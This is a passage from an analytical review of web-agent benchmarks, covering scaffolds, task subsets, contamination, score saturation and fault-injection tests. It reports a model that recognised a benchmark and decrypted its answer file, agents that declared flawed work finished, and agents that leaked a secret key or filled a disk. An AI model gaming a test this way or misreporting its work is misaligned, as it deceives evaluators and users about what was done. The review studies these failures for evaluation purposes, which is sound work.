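Within each group of tasks, the scaffold clearly makes a large difference. Scores from different groups can't be compared in the same way. The model ran at high reasoning effort in the first four rows but at medium effort in Baya, which also had a hand-built list of each site's functions with notes on how to use them. Even Baya's lead over WEB$HELL could come from the choice of tasks. If the 42 tasks that Chow and colleagues dropped as faulty counted as failures, Baya would have passed 423 of 623 tasks, or 67.9%, the same as WEB$HELL.

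WebArena-Pro allows a cleaner comparison because every agent attempts the same 300 tasks with the same evaluator and a 50-step limit. Kerboua and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% in GenericAgent and 48.0% in OpenCode, a scaffold designed for programming. The gap remains on the 221 tasks without audio or video, where the scores were 26.2% and 47.5%, so the two versions' different audio and video tools don't explain it.

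Kerboua and colleagues still warn against attributing such gaps to the model or the scaffold alone. Agents with the same step limit differ in how many tokens they use and how often they look at the page. GenericAgent, for instance, had a cap of 40,000 tokens per step.

### Subsets and step limits

Papers that leave out the same part of WebArena can still use different task sets. *MemGuard* (2026) and *WAREX* (2025) both omit the map site, yet the first covers 684 tasks and the second 660. *WebATLAS* (2025) uses the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite because it considers many of the original tasks impossible, citing a human success rate of only 78%. That rate is weak evidence, because half of the human failures were avoidable mistakes.

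Step limits also vary. *PlugMem* (2026) allows 20 steps on WebArena, down from the original 30. Surfer 2 allows its planner 20 steps and its browsing component up to 50 on the subtasks it receives. In the experiments by Chow and colleagues, ReAct agents stopped after 30 actions, while a rival security system, Untrusted Content Masking, was allowed 120 to match its developers' own tests.

"Steps" and "turns" are different units. In WEB$HELL, one search request also opens and stores the top-ranked pages, which would take a browser agent many clicks.

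### Emergence WebVoyager: common rules for a live benchmark

Developers each run WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites, in their own way. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited the tasks and compared 11 published results. Most of the team work at Emergence AI, whose Agent-E produced two of those results.

Two annotators went through every task and found that the instructions rarely required a particular site, so an agent stuck on a recipe site could search the rest of the web instead. One task says to "book" a hotel near the Louvre when the agent only has to find one. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. Some teams move these forward by eight months and others don't explain what they do, but the choice matters because a later date can take more clicks to reach in a calendar. The results of a search for locksmiths that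 are "open now" depend on the hour and the time zone. About 15% of the tasks, such as finding the men's 100-metre record, hardly need a web agent.

The published results also differed in how teams ran the tasks. Only three of the 11 results included the tester's location, which was India for two and the United States for one. Only three included a policy on CAPTCHAs, which was to count them as failures.

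Several developers changed the task set. The company Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. It reported a score of 89%, or about 523 passes out of 588 tasks, which would fall to 81% if the removed tasks counted as failures. It also had people recheck failures and unclear cases but not passes, so the corrections could only raise the score. Skyvern, another developer, made one task easier by changing the rating required for a cookie recipe from five stars to at least 4.5.

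The revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks and fixes most of these choices in advance:

- Every task names its website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails.
- A script fills in dates a set number of days ahead. One hotel stay, for example, always runs from 20 to 24 days after the test.
- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires.
- Testers may retry an episode after an outage, a rate limit or another outside problem, but never after the agent's own mistake or a bug in its software.
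- Two people judge each task against written criteria, which include acceptable variations of the answer.

Akkil and colleagues also recommend an American internet address, and record a video, the completion time and the final answer for each episode.

The two annotators agreed 95.9% of the time. If each passed about 69% of episodes, that is a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 among outside annotators in the Universal Verifier study. Clear criteria probably explain much of the difference, although the tasks and agents differed too.

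Akkil and colleagues then tested OpenAI's Operator, which completed 68.6% of the tasks. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original WebVoyager. In the new test, Operator scored 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. Episodes lasted between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes.

Several things differed between the two tests, so the 18-point drop does not measure how far OpenAI overstated its result. The revised benchmark has harder tasks and stricter rules, and the websites had changed. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks and did not say how it judged the rest. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same agent in the same week on the old and new tasks, under both sets of rules. A test of one agent also cannot show whether common rules would change the ranking of several agents.

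Surfer 2's 97.1% on "WebVoyager" is even harder to compare with Operator's 68.6%. Its developers tested it on a 590-task subset chosen by another company, used three GPT-4o judges, and replaced Google with Bing in every task that depended on Google. Under the new rules, an agent that used Bing for a Google Maps task would fail.

### Models and software that change

A team that copies every setting from an old paper may still get a different score. Apart from the websites themselves, the most likely causes are the model and the software around it.

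Providers often change the version behind a general model name such as "GPT-4o", and the change can happen from one day to the next, which is why many papers give a dated version. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electronic property of materials. The typical error under one model name shifted by nearly half a unit in a single day, when the provider switched versions.

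A dated model version may not be stable either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a single possible case, from outside web testing. The experiment used GPT-4o's version of 6 August 2024 and was run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect averaged 1.18 on the paper's scale in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were identical and concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation. But exact zeros in all eight runs could also come from a fault, such as replies in a format that the software could no longer read.

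Software drift is easier to control. A new version of the browser or of the Playwright library can change how pages load or which clicks succeed. Testers can freeze every version, but then they miss bug fixes and security updates. The practical alternative is to record the versions, as Chow and colleagues do in listing Playwright 1.58.0 and Chromium 145.0.7632.6.

### What AgentLab's records can detect

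AgentLab has three tools for tracing such changes. One automatically saves the versions of the benchmark and software packages, the operating system, the time and the exact state of the code with each Study. If two scores differ, a tester can compare the records and see, for example, that the browser library changed. The records don't show whether that change caused the difference, and they can't reveal a model update that the provider didn't announce.

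The reproducibility journal is a shared file of past results. One command adds a Study's scores to it, along with the agent's name and the software versions. Comparing entries for the same agent over time can reveal changes that the version numbers don't show, such as an unannounced model update. Small changes, though, would be indistinguishable from the normal variation between runs.

ReproducibilityAgent repeats an old run of AgentLab's standard agent. It carries out the same actions on the same tasks and seeds. AgentLab then displays the old and new prompts side by side with the differences marked, so a tester can see, for example, that a button has moved or a page has a new banner. The first few steps are the most useful to compare, because once a page differs, the old actions may lead somewhere else. Since the actions come from the recording, a replay can't show whether the model would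 still choose them.

Software version checks and page replays are most informative together. Suppose an agent's WebArena score falls by six points in half a year. If the software versions match and the replay shows identical pages, the model is the most likely cause. If the replay shows different pages, the tester should repair the site before attributing the drop to the model.

These records help only if people contribute to them, and there is little sign so far that they do. CUBE's registry has a similar journal for each benchmark, for tracking how reference agents score over time. On 18 June 2026, the journal for ServiceNow's WebArena Verified had no submissions. The registry was only a few months old, and its empty journal doesn't show how often people use AgentLab's. But the incentive to contribute is weak for both, since rerunning last year's agent costs money and rarely leads to a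 publication. AgentLab's public leaderboard offers some recognition by showing the range of reproduced scores beside the original.

### Tasks and answers that agents have seen before

Contamination means that an agent has had access to a benchmark's tasks or answers. This can happen in training, because public benchmarks end up in the web pages that models learn from. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect by adding copies of a mathematics test, MATH, to the training data of small models. A single copy lowered the error below the researchers' estimate for unlimited training on clean data. Further training on fresh material reduced the effect.

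The largest of those models had 344 million parameters, and reciting a solution is easier than completing tasks on a shop's website. On web benchmarks, memorisation probably helps most with questions that have short, fixed answers, such as how much a customer spent in March. A model that has memorised the answer could pass without finding the right page, unless the evaluator also checks the steps it took. Memorisation helps less with placing an order, though a model may still benefit from knowing the site's layout.

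Some agents are openly trained on the test sites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) labels its WebArena result "in-domain" because the agent trained in the same environment. It lists VisualWebArena as outside the training domain because its tasks differ, although two of that benchmark's three sites, the shop and the forum, also appear in WebArena. *PlugMem* split WebArena's tasks into two sets, recorded people solving the tasks its agent had failed in the first set, and gave the agent those recordings when testing it on the second. This is a reasonable way to study memory, but the score isn't comparable with those of agents that had no such help.

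An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this in six sets of medical questions. The main agent they tested, Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions from one older set, MedMCQA. The team reports 97.5% accuracy on 324 of these questions, compared with 84.4% on questions where the agent's searches found only links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaked answers raised the overall score by about three percentage points.

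Wang and colleagues report a maximum inflation of 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but this figure is less reliable. It matches the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where no suspicious link came up (20.8%). The agent retrieved an answer for only three of the 149 questions, so most of the difference must have another cause, such as the questions with suspicious links being easier.

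The effect can also be very small. Anthropic corrected two of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 research questions, after better detection software found more leaked answers. For the multi-agent version, the software flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked the three flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

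The way the model got some of the answers is more worrying than the change in score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model identified the benchmark, found the decryption key in public code and decrypted the entire answer file. Encrypting the answers is therefore weak protection against a capable agent with a browser. Blocking known pages helps, as Kim and colleagues did for pages on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, but new copies of the answers can appear at any time. Self-hosted sites without outside internet access prevent leaks during the test, but not in training. Private or newly written tasks reduce both kinds of leak until someone publishes them.

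### Who should run the test?

On a centrally run leaderboard, such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one team tests every agent with the same tasks, harness and evaluator, which removes most of the differences described in this section. However, the team can only include agents it can access and afford to test, and its choice of scaffold may favour one company's models. A mistake in the central software can also affect many results at once.

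Self-reported scores cover more agents and appear sooner than central results, and they let developers show what an agent can do in the setup designed for it. But the developers choose which tasks to exclude, which judge to use and which run to publish, and they have an interest in a high score. Outside testers may also have a stake in the result, as when a company with its own web agent retests a competitor's. A self-reported score is reasonable evidence of what an agent achieved under its developer's conditions, but central results deserve much more weight for ranking agents from different developers.

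A cheaper compromise would be for developers to run their own agents and submit every trajectory for an independent team to score. WebArena Verified suits this well because it can rescore saved trajectories. Rescoring would remove differences between evaluators and reveal missing tasks. It would not reveal discarded runs or human help, so the independent team would also have to rerun a random sample of tasks.

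### What a report must state

Zhong and colleagues attach a "freeze record" to every result, which ties the score to exact versions of the tasks, agent, environment and evaluator. They exclude any run with missing information about the agent or no final verdict. Their main results use 930 records and leave out 1,184, many of them trial runs and diagnostics. Few teams will build such a system, but its contents, together with the problems above, suggest a minimum that anyone can report:

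- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the runs, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the scaffold's code and full prompts, including any site-specific hints, tools or demonstrations
- the benchmark version and the ID of every task attempted, with a reason for each exclusion or correction
- the limits on steps, tokens and time, with a definition of a step
- the evaluator's version and, for an LLM judge, its model, prompt and voting rule
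- the rules for crashes, retries, CAPTCHAs and human help
- the number of runs, the seeds, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- the browser and software versions, how and when the sites were reset, and the tester's location if any site is live
- any training on the benchmark's sites or tasks, and any pages blocked during the test
- the verdict for every task, with trajectories that others can inspect

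The last item is the most useful, because it lets readers correct for some of the other differences. With a verdict for every task, anyone could recalculate Surfer 2's score on the 581 tasks that Chow and colleagues used. Without one, we know only that the score lies between 57% and 97%. Less detailed results can also help. Kerboua and colleagues give two scores for Kimi 3.1 Pro in OpenCode, 60.7% in their table and 60.3% in the text. Their results for the six categories of site add up to 182 passes out of 300, so the correct figure is 60.7%.

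## Does a high score mean that an agent will work reliably?

In December 2026, *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that three models had scored 98% on 52 office tasks. Six months earlier, the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of much longer computer tasks, had completed 20.6% of 108 workflows. Newer models and shorter tasks probably explain much of the difference, but scoring also contributes, because the 98% includes partial credit and the 20.6% counts only workflows in which the agent got every checked detail right.

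### Office tasks in a browser

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave each agent a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder. The agent had to edit the files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and one turn could include several actions. A program then checked the saved files item by item. In an illustrative task, the agent fills in a missing total, and the program checks that cell C5 contains 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

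GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each earned 98% of the credit, and GPT-6.1 Sol earned 97%. All four lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and scored between 99.5% and 100% on the other 50 tasks. Opus earned full credit on those 50, so it must have earned only about half the credit on the two line-following tasks. The order of the top four therefore depends on two unusual tasks, so it is a poor guide to which model is best at office work.

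The company tried to make the tasks harder, for example by revising them until a model failed and by removing shortcuts, but none of its attempts produced fair tasks that separated the top models by browser skill. Five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misread values were the larger problem, causing between 48% and 100% of the lost points in each of the seven models that the company audited.

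These results are strong evidence that current agents can operate familiar office software, but weaker evidence about how they perform on unfamiliar websites or sites that try to keep bots out.

Agents were much worse at noticing their own mistakes. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. A user who checked only the work that agents had flagged would have missed most of the flawed files. The 400 exclude flawless attempts, so the 87% doesn't show how often a report of finished work is wrong. Similarly, on WebPageBench, most agents declared more tasks finished than the sites had logged.

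### Are other benchmarks near their ceilings?

Artificial Analysis argues that other public browser benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate agents. This is true of some older benchmarks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that the top agent had reached 90.2% by August 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, the desktop benchmark that XLANG Lab repaired in 2025. The browser company Steel.dev lists several WebVoyager scores between 87% and 90%, but developers often got these scores by changing the tasks or using lenient judges.

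A score of 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified leaves about 36 failures in 369 tasks. The audit by Dong and colleagues found that 17.5% of the failures recorded on OSWorld were wrong verdicts. At that rate, about six of the 36 tasks would have been wrongly marked as failures. The repairs in OSWorld-Verified may have lowered the rate, but it also rises as agents improve. An agent that gained another point or two might therefore have become better at satisfying a faulty evaluator.

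The best scores on some newer benchmarks are still well below 100%. The top score on WebArena-Pro was 62.3% in November 2026. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 led with 51.9% on HealthAdminBench, which covers paperwork such as insurance approvals. Later models may have done better.

### OSWorld 2.0: workflows that take people hours

XLANG Lab created OSWorld 2.0 because Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. A typical workflow in the new benchmark takes about 1.6 hours. Agents work on a desktop computer with access to 31 self-hosted websites, including email, banking and team chat.

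In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a PDF guide to an old claims portal, find the right amount among the receipts, trace the payments through email and a bank account, and copy employee details from an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim requires. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

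Each workflow has 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score is the share of workflows in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of credit earned. Epoch AI, a research group, charts the strict score, while Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* ranks agents by the partial one. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would get a strict score of only 44%.

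| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | XLANG Lab's test, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab's test, June 2026 |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | developer's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | developer's own test, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | developer's own test, modified tasks and grading |

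The last three rows come from Steel.dev. Claude Fable 5.1's strict score is twice the best result from June, so 20.6% is not the current limit. The size of the improvement is less certain because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading. Simular, which makes Sai, helped create the benchmark and reported its own score. These results predate the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November.

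Readers can easily mistake a partial score for a success rate. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took Sai's 73% to mean that an agent could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help, but Sai had fully completed only 28% of them. The 98% on office tasks should be compared with Claude Fable 5.1's 77.9%, which also includes partial credit. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between 98% and 20.6%.

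A partial score also depends on how a benchmark divides its tasks into subgoals. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses LLM judges to check them. Claude Opus 5 met 75.7% of the subgoals, although it had scored 83.4% on OSWorld itself. This is odd, because partial credit usually gives a higher score than full completion. The agent may sometimes have reached the right result without meeting every subgoal, or the judges may have been stricter than OSWorld's evaluators.

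In the June tests, agents did much worse on longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No plotted model completed any that take more than 163 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents often failed because they forgot a constraint, missed a message that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. It attributes few failures to clicking or programming. Less than 7% of the agents' activity went to recovering from and repairing errors.

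Some agents also caused harm that a success rate wouldn't reveal. One uploaded a software project as instructed but included a file containing a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of free disk space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. XLANG Lab checked for such side effects on only some of the tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Neither the strict nor the partial score measures how often current agents cause this kind of harm, which a buyer would need to know.

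### What if a page doesn't load?

Most benchmarks run on websites that work properly. *WAREX* tests what happens when they don't, by placing a proxy between the agent's browser and the website.

1. The browser sends its request to the proxy. Testers have installed a certificate that makes the browser trust the proxy, so the proxy can decrypt the request.
2. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the real site.
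3. When the site replies, the proxy checks a settings file that specifies which pages to disturb, how, and when. For example, it may disturb a page only on its third visit.
4. The proxy either passes the reply on unchanged or replaces it with a faulty one.

This works with any benchmark that runs over a network, because testers don't have to change the agent's code or the website.

The main tests used three kinds of fault. A network error caused a ten-second delay followed by an error page. A server error showed the common error code 500. In the third, the page's JavaScript, the code that makes it interactive, arrived ten seconds late, so buttons could be missing or unresponsive. A person would normally refresh the page in all three cases.

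All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o. The REAL benchmark has 112 tasks on replicas of popular sites such as Amazon and Uber. The columns marked "with advice" show the results after the researchers told the agent to refresh the page when a temporary error occurred.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with advice | Server error | Server error, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
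| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

Without the advice, agents often gave up. On WebArena, network errors cut the average episode from 12.6 steps to 3.2, and agents declared tasks impossible almost immediately. The WebVoyager agent coped better with server errors because its instructions already included trying Google when a page failed, but that didn't help when the connection itself seemed to be broken.

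The advice restored nearly all of the lost performance on WebVoyager, so the agent could recover but needed the advice to do so. It helped less on WebArena. On REAL, the drop from 4.5% to 3.6% after network errors is a difference of one task, so the advice probably had little effect either way. *WAREX* gives conflicting figures for the WebVoyager gain after server errors, with 0.25% in the text but 11 percentage points in the detailed results used here.

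Late JavaScript had a less consistent effect. WebVoyager's score rose by about 2%, perhaps because its live sites load so many scripts that delaying a few made little difference. Part of an agent's apparent robustness may come from its browser automation software. Agents using Playwright did noticeably worse once delays exceeded five seconds, while those using Selenium did so only beyond 30 seconds.

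A separate test on REAL used a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks, and the open models Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-OSS in 97 and 110. Some agents then tried to continue their original task on the wrong site, for example by searching it for a laptop. Newer models may be harder to fool. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat its predecessor on every reported test of malicious instructions hidden in content. But those tests compare two recent models and differ from the one on REAL, so they don't show how often Opus 5.5 would click the bitcoin offer.

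These results are too old to show how much faults would lower a current agent's score. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the WebArena agent was weak even for that year. It scored 12.4% without faults, compared with 31.4% for GPT-4o in the BrowserGym experiment. A current model might refresh a failed page without being advised to, which would remove most of the WebVoyager drop.

### StressWeb: one change at a time

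In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and made six disturbed versions of each site. An AI agent generated the sites, and people checked and corrected them. The tasks stay the same across versions, so testers can compare an agent's results on the clean site with its results after a single change.

Two of the changes affect how the agent perceives a page. One resizes, rotates and moves elements, and the other adds clutter to the code, such as hidden decoys and broken-up text. Two more change what an action does, so that some buttons need a double click. Only one of these two displays a notice about the new rule. Of the last two changes, one interrupts the task with pop-ups, and the other gives each click or text entry a 35% chance of failing.

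Bai and colleagues tested eight models. The table shows the share of checkpoints passed by five of those models and by a group of computer science graduate students.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 55.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 61.4% | 100% |
| Distorted layout | 49.1% | 41.6% | 45.7% | 53.7% | 54.8% | 100% |
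| Cluttered code | 49.6% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 55.2% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Failing actions | 45.5% | 47.7% | 47.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Pop-ups | 39.8% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 49.0% | 50.3% | 100% |
| Double click, with notice | 29.0% | 39.0% | 31.6% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 100% |
| Double click, no notice | 23.4% | 28.9% | 25.4% | 28.9% | 33.7% | 100% |

When 35% of actions fail, an agent that never repeats a failed action would complete a seven-action task only 5% of the time (0.65⁷). The models' scores fell by only 7 to 10 points, so the models must often have tried again. People needed 10.3 steps instead of 7.0, close to the 10.8 it would take to repeat each failed action until it worked.

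The double-click rule caused the largest losses because repeating a single click doesn't help. An agent has to realise that the site's rules have changed. The notice raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by ten points and GPT-5.2's by less than six, but both still scored far lower than on the clean site.

The clean results are also odd. People finished the tasks in seven steps on average, yet these models took 49 to 66 steps and passed little more than half of the checkpoints. o4-mini, a small model, beat GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in nearly every condition. Perhaps the scaffold, which gave every model the page's HTML and several screenshots, made the stronger models perform worse. If so, the table reflects the scaffold as well as the models, and a better scaffold might also reduce the losses from disturbances.

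OSWorld 2.0 gives limited newer evidence on changing conditions. In ten of its workflows, new messages change the task while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned about 45% to 46% of the credit on these and about 49% over all workflows. With only ten tasks, a gap that small could easily have causes other than the mid-task changes. To find out whether current agents are robust, testers could rerun WAREX and StressWeb with the models that scored 98% on office work, which would take much less work than building another benchmark.

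### How often do such faults occur in real use?

The faults injected in these tests may be rarer or harsher than real ones. This is probably true of StressWeb's failing actions, since few people would keep using a site that ignored a third of their clicks. *WAREX* based its faults on published studies of web errors, but those studies date from 2005 to 2011, so they show that such errors happen but not how common they are today.

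Frequency matters a great deal. If a share *f* of episodes meets a fault, the overall success rate is

(1 − *f*) × success without the fault + *f* × success with the fault

On WebVoyager, the success rate was 42% without network errors and 2% with them. If one episode in 100 had such an error, the overall rate would fall only to 41.6%. With one in ten it would be 38%, and with half of all episodes it would be 22%. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a negligible or a severe problem, depending on how often network errors occur.

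Real conditions can also be harsher than the tests. Refreshing won't remove the bot detection that stopped agents on several ClawBench sites, or end a long outage. It can even cause a duplicate purchase. If a site accepts an order but the confirmation page doesn't load, an agent that refreshes and submits again may buy the item twice. Checking the order history first would prevent this. The best response depends on whether the agent was reading or buying, and the WAREX advice doesn't distinguish between the two.

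Data from ordinary use could settle how far to trust these tests. A company that runs web agents could take a random sample of its customers' sessions and record how often each kind of fault occurred, how long it lasted, and whether the agent recovered or a person had to take over. Testers could then inject faults at the same rates. The sample would have to include sessions that users abandoned, and people would have to check the outcomes, because agents often report flawed work as done. The company could probably publish only the counts, since the sessions may contain emails and bank details. Neither *WAREX* nor *StressWeb* includes such data.

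Such a sample would also show which tasks people give to agents. OSWorld 2.0 is meant to be realistic, but trained annotators devised about 90% of its workflows, drawing on Reddit discussions, tutorials and their own work. If customers mostly ask for short, routine jobs, the benchmark will understate how well agents perform in practice. It could also overstate their performance, because its instructions went through several rounds of checking and a customer's request may be vague.

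Epoch AI tested models more directly, by giving them real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee, though they included the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. This is one employer's standard, and it may be high. But these models are newer than those in the OSWorld 2.0 table, so the result is good evidence that even the highest benchmark scores don't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

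### When the best agents tie

If several agents score 98%, a buyer can learn more from their prices, speed and remaining errors than from their ranking. In the Artificial Analysis test, an attempt cost $0.17 with GPT-6.1 Terra and $2.90 with Claude Opus 5.5.

Whether Opus is worth the extra $2,730 depends on how the errors are distributed. Leaving out the two line-drawing tasks, Opus scored 100% and Terra 99.6%, a gap that may be due to chance. If Terra lost the other 0.4% by failing whole tasks, it would fail four in 1,000, and avoiding each failure would cost about $680. If it lost the 0.4% through single mistakes in files with 20 checked items, about 80 files in 1,000 would contain a mistake, and avoiding each flawed file would cost about $34. Both cases give the same average score, but a company preparing tax forms might pay $34 to avoid a flawed file and refuse to pay $680.

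Checking an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. If a person paid $30 an hour spends three minutes on each file, the check costs $1.50, nearly nine times as much as Terra's attempt. An agent that reliably flagged its doubtful files would save most of that expense, because a person would need to check only those. None of the top scores measures this ability.

Running the same agent again is only a partial substitute for checking its work. For four of the models, including Terra, between 29% and 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so two attempts that agree may share the same error. The other errors varied between attempts, so disagreement is a useful sign that someone should look at the file. Consistency also varies by task. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, a set of data analysis questions, the best model had a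 pass^5 of only 62.5%.

Users can learn to expect recurring errors. A company that knows its agent can't follow drawn lines can assign people to the jobs that require it, but it can't plan around a mistake that appears in a random tenth of files.

Speed differs as much as price. Artificial Analysis estimates that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol take 1.5 minutes per office task, Claude Opus 5.5 takes 7.8 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes about an hour. These figures count only the time to generate text, so a real task would take longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports times for the much longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0, based on simulated delays: about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored higher, earning 72.6% of the credit compared with 65.7% for Sol.

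On long workflows, a completed job can cost much more than a single attempt. In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and GPT-5.5 about $26. Dividing these costs by the agents' strict scores gives about $350 and $200 per completed workflow, so GPT-5.5 was cheaper despite its lower score. Sai's reported cost of $15.70 per attempt comes to about $56 per completed workflow. These figures assume that someone can tell at no cost which workflows the agent completed, and that the failed ones do no harm.

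A buyer may not need a web agent at all for work on a company's own files. When Artificial Analysis let the top models edit the same files with code instead of a browser, the models scored two to three points higher at a half to a third of the cost. A browser is still necessary for sites that offer no other means of access.
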